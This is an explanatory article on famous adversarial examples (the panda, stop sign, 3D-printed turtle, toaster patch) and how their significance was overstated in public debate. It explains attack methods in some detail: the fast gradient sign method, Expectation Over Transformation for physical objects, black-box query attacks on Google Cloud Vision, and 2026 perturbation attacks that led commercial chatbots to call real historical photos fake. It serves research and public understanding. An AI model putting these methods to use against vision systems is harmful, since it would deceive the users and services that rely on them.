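# Famous adversarial examples in public debate and AI policy: the panda, the stop sign, the turtle and the patch

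## What adversarial examples are and which demonstrations became famous

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. It may be a photograph, a sound recording, an email or a physical object in front of a camera. OpenAI's explainer *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares such inputs to optical illusions for machines. Between 2014 and 2019, researchers produced several that became well known outside computer science: a photograph of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon, a stop sign with stickers that a network classified as a speed limit sign, a plastic turtle that was classified as a rifle, and a printed patch that caused nearly anything to be classified as a toaster. Journalists, defence agencies and critics of the technology have used them as shorthand for unreliable AI. Whether the examples justify that use depends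 on details the shorthand omits, such as what kind of system gave the wrong answer.

### From pixels to a label

Most of the famous examples fooled an image classifier, a model that assigns one label to a whole image. To such a model a photograph is a long list of numbers recording the colour of each pixel. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of the field, write the classifier as a function that takes $n$ numbers and returns one of $k$ labels:

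$$f: \mathbb{R}^n \to \{1, 2, \dots, k\}$$

In a deep neural network, this function is a chain of simpler ones called layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. A training program runs the network on a large collection of labelled pictures and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors.

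The last layer produces one raw number $z_i$ for each label, and a formula called the softmax turns these into values between 0 and 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier can only label pictures as cat, dog or fox, and its raw outputs for one picture are 5, 2 and 1. The softmax function converts these to 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the classifier labels the picture "cat" with a confidence score of 0.936. The three values always add up to one, so even for a photograph of a bicycle, the classifier would divide 100% among cat, dog and fox.

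A confidence score therefore looks like a probability, but it has to be compared with outcomes before it can be treated as the chance of being right. Of 100 predictions made at 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Researchers call a model that passes this check calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of the time mostly failed it. The paper compared a small network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network of a 2016 design on the same set of pictures. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the new one was more accurate but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. This is partly because training rewards higher scores even after a large network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some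 newer families of networks are both accurate and well calibrated.

Good calibration would not make the confidence score reliable against an attacker, because calibration is an average over ordinary pictures and an attacker looks for the exceptions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) also altered images of handwritten digits in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the paper with the panda. One of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

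A classifier gives one answer for a whole picture, so the object must already be framed. A detector finds the objects in a scene and labels each one. A classifier alone is of little use in a car, whose camera films a street with several signs, pedestrians and parked vans. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains in its taxonomy of attacks that detectors are also harder to fool, because an attacker must defeat the labelling in many candidate boxes of different sizes rather than in a single picture.

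The later dispute over cars depends on the difference between classifiers and detectors. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put the stickers on the stop sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They attacked classifiers and declared detectors outside the scope of their paper. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) points out that Eykholt's team cropped the sign out of each video frame before giving it to the classifier.

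### The vocabulary of attacks

A perturbation is the change that turns an ordinary input into an adversarial example. In the panda's case, it was a faint pattern spread over the whole photograph. The definition doesn't require the change to be invisible, although much of the research does. Serban and colleagues note that early work on spam allowed an attacker to rewrite an entire email, while researchers after 2013 have looked for the smallest change that works. They think this preference has misled people about security, because a machine can't tell a small perturbation from a large one. Robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs are altered.

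An attack is targeted when it aims at one chosen wrong answer. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that made face-recognition networks identify a male researcher as the actress Milla Jovovich. They used other frames for untargeted attacks, which aimed only to have the wearer identified as someone else.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights, as Sharif and colleagues did when they computed most of their frames. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and may, for example, only be able to send pictures to an online service and see the labels it returns. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. The term "black-box" can overstate the attacker's ignorance. In *Wild Patterns*, a history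 of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) observe that anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that it works on pixels and that its makers trained it on pictures of animals.

An adversarial example made for one model tends to fool others. This tendency, called transfer, narrows the gap between the two kinds of attack, because an attacker who cannot inspect the target can train a substitute, build an adversarial example against it and submit that example to the target. OpenAI cited transfer to explain why hiding a model's internals is a weak defence.

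A physical attack uses a real object or sound that a camera or microphone must pick up. In an experiment described in OpenAI's explainer, researchers printed an altered picture of a washing machine on plain paper and photographed it with a smartphone, and a classifier labelled it a safe. Eykholt and colleagues say such attacks are difficult because distance, angle and light vary, printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and a camera may not register a perturbation as faint as the panda's. This is why the famous physical examples have visible stickers, frames and patches.

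The last term, threat model, covers what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For the stop sign, the attacker wants a vehicle to mistake it for a specific other sign, has full knowledge of the classifier, and can put stickers on the sign but cannot touch the vehicle's software. Stating the threat model lets readers ask whether such an attacker exists. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that it would be easier to put a bag over the sign.

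### Spam filters first, then photographs

NIST traces early adversarial examples to theoretical work from 1988 and to 2004, when two groups of researchers attacked spam filters. Those filters were linear classifiers, which added up a weight for each word and compared the total with a threshold. A spammer could get a readable message past the filter by misspelling words that counted against it and adding words typical of honest mail. Many accounts date the first adversarial examples to 2014, which Biggio and Roli call the field's primary misconception.

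Spammers were attacking filters that people relied on a decade before the panda. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside attached images, where text filters could not find it. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from images. The spammers then added random noise to the images, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots.

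By 2013 the method had become general. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that they put online in 2017, attacked software that detects malicious PDF files. Let $g(x)$ be the detector's score for a file $x$, positive if the file looks malicious. Starting from a malicious file $x^0$, the attacker solves

$$x^* = \arg\min_x\, g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

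The attacker looks for the file that the detector scores as least malicious within a permitted distance of the original, using the gradient to find the direction in which a small change lowers the score fastest. Removing content from a PDF was not feasible, so the attacker could only add it. Biggio and colleagues argue that an attacker should seek a wrong answer with high confidence rather than stop as soon as the label flips, because the defender could catch a file that barely evades detection by shifting the threshold slightly. They found the detectors easy to evade, and they described a version for attackers with limited knowledge, who collect similar files and train a stand-in for the detector.

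In the same year, and independently, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tried something similar on photographs. Sharif and colleagues give the search in this form:

$$\arg\min_r \big( |f(x+r) - h_t| + \kappa |r| \big)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $r$ the perturbation and $f(x+r)$ the network's list of confidence scores for the altered picture. The list $h_t$ puts all the confidence on the label the attacker wants. The first term pulls the network's output towards that label, the second keeps the perturbation small, and the constant $\kappa$ sets the balance between them. With this search, Szegedy and colleagues altered a series of ordinary photographs in ways that people could not see, and AlexNet, the network that won the leading image-recognition contest in 2012, labelled every one of them an ostrich. Networks with a different design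 or different training pictures often misclassified the same altered pictures. Szegedy and colleagues named these inputs adversarial examples.

The mathematics was close to that of the PDF attack, yet the photographs drew far more attention. Anyone can see why a filter passes a spam message padded with words typical of legitimate email. Nothing in the photographs explained why a network that was among the best of its time classified them as ostriches. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers proposing defences or related work in the two years before they wrote. NIST counts more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

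### The famous demonstrations

Seven demonstrations carried the idea to the public. The years are those by which people usually know them.

| Year | What the researchers altered | What the system made of it | System fooled | Product in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A digital photograph of a panda, by an imperceptible amount | A gibbon | GoogLeNet, a research network | No |
| 2016 | Eyeglass frames, with a printed pattern | Another person, or nobody in particular | One public face-recognition network and two that the researchers trained; in a further test, a commercial system | Only in the further test |
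| 2016 | Spoken commands, distorted until people could hardly understand them | Valid commands | The speech recognition in Google's phone assistant, and an open-source recogniser | Yes, the phone assistant |
| 2017 | A real stop sign, with black and white stickers | A "Speed Limit 45" sign | Road-sign classifiers that the researchers built | No |
| 2017 | The surface of a 3D-printed turtle | A rifle | Inception-v3, a public research network | No |
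| 2017 | A scene, by adding a printed patch | A toaster | Public research classifiers | No |
| 2019 (preprint 2018) | Digital medical images | A different diagnosis | Diagnostic classifiers that the researchers trained | No |

Only two of the seven rows involve a commercial system. The stop sign test did not use one, although people associate it with self-driving cars. Eykholt and colleagues filmed the sign while driving towards it, then ran the frames through their own classifier.

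Researchers test white-box attacks on research networks partly because these attacks need the model's weights, which companies rarely publish. Eykholt and colleagues add that an attacker might reconstruct a vehicle's model by reverse engineering, and that anyone designing a defence has to know what a powerful attacker can do. NIST also justifies white-box tests as a check against the worst case. However, a worst-case result on a research network is weak evidence of how often or how easily a product fails.

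People also study adversarial examples for different reasons. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in an annotated bibliography, *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018), is less interested in them as security holes than in what they show about how networks work. A research network is adequate for that purpose, and it hardly matters whether a criminal would use the attack. The turtle can therefore be good evidence about how networks process images even if it is poor evidence of danger to the public.

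Four questions help to keep these matters apart: what the researchers showed, which system they showed it on, what people said the work showed, and what later tests found.

Sharif and colleagues tested printed eyeglass frames on their own face-recognition networks, which were trained to recognise either ten or 143 people. The three wearers, all authors of the paper, escaped recognition at least 80% of the time. Impersonation was much less consistent. One wearer passed for Milla Jovovich in about 88% of attempts, while another passed for the actor Clive Owen in only 16%. NIST, in its introduction, lists among well-known cases people in glasses "misidentified in high-security settings", which goes well beyond what a test of three researchers on their own networks can support.

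In October 2017, Lu and colleagues reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that common detectors still recognised the stickered stop sign. By July 2018, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* had described redesigned posters and stickers that made a detector miss a stop sign.

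## The panda labelled a gibbon

The best-known figure in the field shows three square pictures in a row, with a plus sign and an equals sign between them. The left one is a photograph of a giant panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 1,000 possible labels, classifies it as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The middle one is coloured speckle, which the network classifies as "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence. The right one looks like the same photograph of the panda, but the network classifies it as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues published the figure in 2014 to illustrate a fast way of making adversarial examples.

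The figure shows the speckle pattern at full strength, with the factor 0.007 beside it, so the pattern added to the photograph is about 140 times fainter than the one the reader sees. The label "nematode" means very little at such a low score. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, explain that the pattern's structure depends on the network's weights, so it is not random noise, although people cannot recognise anything in it even at full strength.

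### How the attack works

Training adjusts a network's weights, $\theta$, to lower the loss, $J(\theta, x, y)$, which measures the network's error on a picture $x$ with correct label $y$. The attack keeps the weights fixed. It computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, then changes the pixels to raise the loss.

Write $g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$ for the gradient with respect to the picture and $\eta$ for the perturbation. For small changes,

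$$J(\theta, x + \eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \eta_i$$

The attacker may change each input number by at most $\varepsilon$. Each term of the sum is largest when $\eta_i$ has the full size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$, so the best perturbation under this limit is

$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient with one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to solve an optimisation problem for each picture they made the network label an ostrich.

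The attack is untargeted because the formula pushes the picture away from "panda" without specifying another label. The classifier happened to label the result a gibbon. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, describes a targeted version that puts the attacker's chosen label into the loss and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Why should such a faint pattern matter? Many researchers at the time suspected that deep networks were too irregular, with outputs that jumped about between training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that the networks were too linear. Take a model that computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. The perturbation changes the score by

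$$w^\top (x + \eta) - w^\top x = w^\top \eta$$

With $\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(w)$, every term in the sum is positive. If the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have an average size of $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

GoogLeNet takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 inputs. In an invented example where every weight has size 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.007, the score rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the signs of the perturbation were random, most of the changes would cancel and the typical shift would be $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, about 0.03. In the earlier example of a classifier for cats, dogs and foxes, adding 10.5 to the raw output for "dog" would raise its confidence from 0.047 to 0.999,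 while adding 0.03 would raise it only to 0.048.

A deep network is not a single weighted sum, so the formula is only approximate for GoogLeNet, and the explanation is a hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues supported it with a simple linear classifier, for which the formula is exact. The classifier distinguished handwritten threes from sevens, and altering the images raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also tried a strongly non-linear type of network, which still mislabelled 55.4% of altered digits, but with low confidence. These results fit the hypothesis but do not prove it. A decade later, Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Position* (2025) that the field had made little progress and that researchers still struggled to fully understand why these weaknesses exist.

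### The numbers behind the picture

The panda example shows only that one such picture exists. The claim that the method works reliably rested on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten categories).

| Test images | Classifier | Largest change, $\varepsilon$ | Error rate on altered images | Average confidence in the wrong labels |
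|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Single-layer classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network, a neural network design of the time | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The scientific argument rested on these results, but few retellings mention that the high error rates on digits came from visible changes, unlike the change to the panda. MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.25 is a quarter of the whole range. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the choice on the ground that each pixel of a digit records little more than ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but the paper illustrated invisible changes with only one photograph.

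The paper also tested adversarial training as a remedy, mixing new adversarial examples into the training pictures. This cut the maxout network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped. The error rate was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. This follows from the linear argument, because random changes mostly cancel out.

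### What the picture hides

Anyone who copies the right-hand panda from the paper and runs it through GoogLeNet is probably testing the original image. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post for the data-science site KDnuggets, Goodfellow explains that the attack changed the 32-bit numbers that enter the network by too little to alter the 8-bit image used for publication. Slides from a 2015 University of Toronto course give the reasoning behind the step size of 0.007. If pixel values run from -1 to 1, each of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file spans about 0.008, which is slightly more than the step. Elsayed and colleagues, including Goodfellow, also say that a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store the perturbation.

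The panda attack, as published, needs someone who can feed numbers straight into the network. It would not work if the picture were emailed or photographed. Some other adversarial examples don't have this limit. The printed picture of a washing machine was still mislabelled when photographed with a smartphone. Other researchers later made Inception-v3, the network in the turtle experiment, mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change that an image file can store.

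The panda is also a selected example. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an error rate of about 63% to 69% for the fast gradient sign method on ImageNet, with changes of 2 to 32 brightness levels. ImageNet is the photograph collection that supplies GoogLeNet's labels. Roughly a third of the altered photographs therefore kept their correct label, and the errors include pictures that the classifier would have mislabelled anyway. GoogLeNet's confidence in the correct label for the unaltered panda photograph was not very high.

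Finally, the attacker had access to all of the network's weights. Attackers without such access can sometimes use an image made to fool one model against another, but Elsayed and colleagues describe the panda as having only a "moderate but limited" ability to fool other models, or even the same model after someone rotates or rescales the picture.

### Goodfellow's list of misconceptions

Goodfellow wrote the KDnuggets post because such mistakes had "captured the public imagination" and misconceptions had spread with them. The post lists eight myths, each followed by a fact.

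According to some of the corrections, the problem is not unique to deep learning. Goodfellow had made adversarial examples for every kind of model he tested, including nearest neighbour, an old method that labels an input by its most similar training examples. Most of the other corrections make the problem look larger than readers might have supposed. Adversarial examples are not rare among possible inputs, since one network classified roughly 70% of random noise samples as horses. Averaging several models, adding noise during training and other standard remedies had failed. Refusing to process suspicious inputs does not fully solve the problem, because a spammer benefits whenever a filter declines to classify a message. An attacker also does not need access to the model, because adversarial examples transfer between models.

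In the first entry, Goodfellow answered the myth that adversarial examples don't matter because they do not occur in practice. He replied that they do occur where there is a real adversary, and that training against them also makes a model more accurate on ordinary inputs. The second claim was true on MNIST but has held up poorly on larger and more varied test sets. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) used such sets to compare 186 adversarially trained classifiers with undefended models of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained classifiers lost between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on average, depending on the test. Only two were more accurate than the undefended models, each by about 0.4 points.

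Goodfellow also wrote that people can tell they are not affected by the same kind of adversarial examples as machines. He later qualified this claim in a study with Elsayed and other colleagues. They made perturbations that fooled ten image classifiers at once, then showed the pictures to 38 people for a fraction of a second and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The perturbations influenced their choices. But the effect mostly depended on the brief exposure, and the perturbations were far larger than the panda's, so the study does not show that people are as easy to fool as GoogLeNet.

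As a correction of public understanding, the list barely addresses whether anyone could use the panda attack against a product, which a newspaper reader would want to know. Spam filtering is the only practical case Goodfellow mentions. The fact that the published image does not carry the attack appears in the caption, not among the myths the list corrects.

### How it became the standard figure

The panda image appeared in teaching material within a year, in the Toronto slides, and teachers still use it. *Adversarial example using FGSM*, a tutorial from the makers of the widely used machine-learning library TensorFlow, calls it one of the most famous adversarial images. The 2019 review and a review for radiologists both reprint it. Lecture slides from 2024 at the University of Southern California use it as a "reality check" just after a timeline that shows machines overtaking human accuracy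 in image recognition.

One can only guess why this picture became more famous than the ostriches, which had made much the same point a year earlier. The layout probably helped, because it is an equation made of pictures that a reader can follow without knowing what a gradient is. The animals are harmless, so the figure suits a lecture or a newspaper and raises no awkward question about who would carry out the attack. The network is also far more confident in the wrong answer than it was in the right one, which makes the error look like more than a slip. A student can reproduce the method with a few lines of code, which was not possible with the earlier search.

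The panda figure may have encouraged the false belief that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition, because its two pandas look identical. Elsayed and colleagues list this belief as a common misunderstanding.

### Small perturbations in 2025 and 2026

Rando and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem, because the attacker's aim and limits are much clearer than in attacks on chatbots, and say it remains largely unsolved. The most widely used measure is RobustBench, a public ranking that tests defended classifiers with a fixed set of four strong attacks. According to Bunzel, the best classifier for CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, and 75.28% when the attacks may change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels. The best for ImageNet scores 78.80% on ordinary pictures and 62.12% under attack, with a limit of 4 levels. In both cases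 the attacks turn about one in five correct answers into wrong ones. This is progress, since the limits are several times the size of the panda's perturbation, but nobody would accept such a failure rate in a security product. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024.

Attention has moved to commercial chatbots that accept pictures. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) call the panda a canonical demonstration and concede that critics reasonably asked "so what?" They answer that people now ask chatbots to check facts in pictures. They altered eight photographs of historical events, including the Moon landing, and asked six models whether the events were real. They had no access to the models' internals, so they used public image-recognition models to work out the alterations, hoping the changes would also fool the chatbots.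 They used only methods known for about a decade. Grok 4.2 called the events fake in 97.5% of trials, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. Most of their attacks changed each colour value by at most 8 levels, although pictures with prominent text needed up to 32.

An attack's success depends heavily on how much it changes the image. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, both tried to make commercial models describe a picture chosen by the attacker instead of the one they were shown.

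| Largest change, in levels out of 255 | Six commercial models, average (Nie and colleagues) | GPT-5 (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (same) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (same) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Not reported | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 | 47.7% | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 12 | 67.3% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 16 | 81.4% | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The panda's perturbation was smaller than one level, and the falling rates suggest that such a faint change would seldom mislead these models. But a low rate does not show that a model is safe. Nie and colleagues used a different attack and misled a Claude 4.6 model 40% of the time at 8 levels. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. They misled GPT-5.5 64% of the time when it answered directly and 70% of the time when it reasoned at length.

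Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's examples include a photograph of a panda that three commercial chatbots described as a dog. Unlike the panda of 2014, this one was uploaded through the chatbots' ordinary web pages. In the same project, heavy JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-5 only from 94% to 92% on a sample of 50 pictures. Averaging neighbouring pixels lowered it to 56%.

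## The 3D-printed turtle labelled a rifle

The panda's perturbation was so faint that it would be lost if the image were photographed. In 2017 some researchers doubted that any adversarial example could fool a classifier when the object was filmed from many angles. Members of labsix, an independent research group run by MIT students, made the turtle in response. The colour pattern on its plastic surface led an image classifier to label it a rifle from most directions.

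### Printed photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, had already shown that some altered pictures still fool a classifier when photographed. They printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. Software used QR codes in the corners of the page to crop and straighten each picture, then passed it to Inception-v3. The washing machine that a classifier labelled a safe comes from this project.

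Printing and photographing the pictures weakened some attacks more than others. With the fast gradient sign method and changes of up to 16 levels out of 255, Inception-v3 labelled 36% of the altered pictures correctly, both before printing and in the photographs. It labelled 80% of the photographs of unaltered prints correctly. A second attack changed each picture in many small steps towards the label with the lowest confidence score. It cut accuracy to 1% on the digital files, but only to 60% in the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues think that the second attack's finer perturbations depend on exact pixel values, which a printer and a camera do not preserve.

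The researchers had not tried to make their pictures survive being photographed, so they expected attacks designed for this to work better. But their test was easier for the attack than a camera on a moving car would be, because they pointed the camera roughly straight at the page, in ordinary indoor light, and the software removed most of the remaining tilt.

### The doubt about moving cameras

A year later, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, photographed altered stop signs, printed on A4 paper, from two distances. At half a metre, an open-source detector found the signs altered by one attack only 45% as often as unaltered prints. At a metre and a half, it found them 96% as often. Lu and colleagues inferred that a self-driving car approaching such a sign would recognise it in most video frames. They wrote that adversarial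 examples might be reduced to "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could make ones that worked under most viewing conditions. The paper's title omits that condition. Another attack they tested also worked better from the greater distance.

Athalye (2017) replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for OpenAI, and agreed that ordinary attacks are fragile. He had altered a photograph of a tabby cat so that Inception-v3 labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the correct label. He suspected, though, that an attacker who prepared for such changes could overcome them.

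Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, tested this on the cat with "oil filter" as the target label, seeking a perturbation that would work at any enlargement from one to five times. An ordinary attack worked only at the original size. An attack computed for five fixed sizes worked at those five but failed at sizes in between. An attack computed over sizes drawn at random from the whole range worked throughout it.

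### Expectation Over Transformation

Athalye and Sutskever called the successful method Expectation Over Transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues extended it to solid objects in a later version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*.

An attacker who makes an object controls its texture, meaning the colours on its surface, but not the picture that reaches the classifier. Write $x$ for the original texture and $x'$ for the altered one. A transformation $t$ stands for one way of viewing the object, with a particular angle, distance and light, so the classifier receives $t(x')$. If $T$ is the distribution of views that the attacker wants to cover and $y$ the target label, EOT looks for

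$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \varepsilon$$

The search alters the object to maximise the classifier's average confidence in the target label across all the views, while keeping it looking much like the original. The distance $d$ measures colour differences roughly as people see them.

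The logarithm penalises textures for views in which the attack fails badly. Suppose one texture gives "rifle" a confidence of 0.99 from three directions and 0.01 from a fourth, while another gives it 0.70 from all four. The first has the higher average confidence, 0.745 against 0.70, but its average logarithm is lower, -1.16 against -0.36. EOT therefore scores the second texture higher, because it works from all four directions.

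For the turtle, the procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers chose the distribution of views. It covered every rotation, small sideways shifts, a range of camera distances, plain backgrounds, brightness from about half to double, camera noise, and errors in the printed colours, which varied from one print to the next.
2. A program drew views at random from this distribution and rendered the turtle in each. The renderer computed every pixel as a weighted sum of points on the texture, so the program could work out how each point affected the classifier's output.
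3. The program changed the texture slightly in the direction that raised the objective, then repeated the process with new views.
4. The researchers printed the finished model on a commercial full-colour 3D printer.

The simulated camera distances ranged only from 2.5 to 3 units in the renderer, so the farthest was just 20% greater than the nearest. Lu and colleagues had worried about a car driving towards a sign, which looks many times larger by the end of the approach. The turtle is much better evidence against the objection about angles than against the one about distance, where the enlarged cat is stronger evidence. The 2018 version of the paper also warns that EOT guarantees nothing for views outside the chosen distribution.

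*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) supports the basic idea. It repeated the printed-photograph experiment with six pictures. Printing destroyed the ordinary attacks, so the classifier labelled the pictures correctly, but attacks that accounted for the printing and photographing reduced its accuracy to zero in many cases.

### What the classifier made of the printed objects

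Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT in simulation, on five 3D models with 20 random target labels each. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 84% of views, but the share for individual objects ranged from 0% to 100%. A simulated turtle meant to be labelled "jigsaw puzzle" worked well. Another, meant to be labelled "Bouvier des Flandres", a dog breed, mostly failed, and the classifier's confidence in that label was 1%, 6%, 21% and 84% in four sample views.

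They then printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each.

| Printed object and target label | Target label | Another wrong label | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of the turtle and the baseball correctly every time. The researchers photographed the objects while walking around them and moving them up and down, so the viewpoints varied widely but were not a random sample. Many of the other wrong labels were similar to the target label. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the classifier often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery".

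One such object is enough to refute the claim that a change of viewpoint protects a classifier. But the results were less consistent than public accounts suggested. In its announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), labsix wrote that the turtle was classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball as an espresso "at every angle", although 41 of 100 photographs of the baseball were not classified as espresso. Quartz reported that the method worked with "nearly 100% accuracy" on the printed objects.

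The announcement also introduced a tabby cat labelled guacamole, which people often mention with the turtle. Unlike the turtle, the cat was an ordinary adversarial example, and a slight rotation made the classifier label it a tabby cat again.

All these results come from Inception-v3, with white-box access. Google researchers developed the network, so headlines referred to Google's AI, but it was a public research model, not a Google product or a security scanner. It had to choose one of 1,000 labels for each photograph, and the turtle was always near the centre of the frame. Athalye told Vanian (2017), in *Why Google's Artificial Intelligence Confused a Turtle for a Rifle*, that image-recognition software from Microsoft and the University of Oxford had also made mistakes, but the 2017 paper gives no figures for either.

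### The attack on Google's Cloud Vision

Seven weeks after announcing the turtle, labsix acknowledged that the main gap in its earlier work was the white-box assumption. *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017) describes that assumption as "rarely applicable" to systems in use. The post introduces an attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of labels for any picture a customer uploads.

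Cloud Vision does not reveal its weights, so the attacker cannot compute a gradient directly. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, estimated it instead. They added many random patterns $\delta_i$ to a picture $x$, submitted the results and recorded the score $F$ for the label of interest. With $n$ patterns of strength $\sigma$, the estimate is

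$$\nabla F(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\, F(x + \sigma \delta_i)$$

Patterns that raise the score count for more in the sum, so it points roughly towards a higher score.

The team wanted Cloud Vision to label a photograph of skiers "dog", but the service listed only its most likely labels, and "dog" was not among them, so they had no score to raise. Instead, they started from a photograph of a dog and changed it in small steps into the picture of the skiers, keeping "dog" on the list at every step. The finished picture looked like the skiers, and Cloud Vision gave "dog" a score of 91%. It also returned "snow" at 84% and "winter" at 67%, both correct for the scene. The attack could change each colour value by up to a tenth of its range, about 25 levels out of 255, far more than in the panda example.

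In an untargeted attack, the team altered a photograph of rifles to lower the score of every label related to guns. Morris (2017) reported in *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns* that the service then labelled the picture as probably a helicopter. This error is closer to what worries people about security systems than a turtle labelled a rifle. Morris also noted that the trick relied on altering a flat digital image.

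Such attacks need many queries. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how many were needed to attack Inception-v3 without access to its internals. The median was 11,550 queries when the model returned every confidence score, 49,624 when it returned only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million when it returned only the label. At the time, Clarifai, another company with an image-recognition service, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions. At that price, 49,624 queries would cost about $120 and 2.7 million about $6,500.

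None of the attacks on Cloud Vision used a physical object. The team did combine EOT with black-box access in a test on Inception-v3, using ten digital pictures that had to keep fooling the network when rotated by up to 30 degrees. Each took 3.78 million queries on average, about 150 times as many as an ordinary black-box example. The turtle fooled a research network, and the picture of skiers that fooled Cloud Vision was digital, so neither experiment produced a physical object that fooled a product.

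### The choice of "rifle"

Athalye told a reporter for Digital Trends' *That turtle is a gun!* that the team had chosen the labels "rifle" and "espresso" uniformly at random, so the turtle got its alarming label by chance. The baseball from the same experiment was labelled espresso, which does not bring to mind airports, police or armed intruders.

The rifle label also makes it easy to overlook that the mistake is a false alarm. If a scanner labelled a toy turtle a rifle, a guard could open the bag and see the error. False alarms can be dangerous, for instance if a camera system calls armed police, but the usual fear is that a scanner will miss a real weapon. EOT could in principle be used to cause that kind of error, since it accepts any object and any target label, but the team did not print a disguised weapon.

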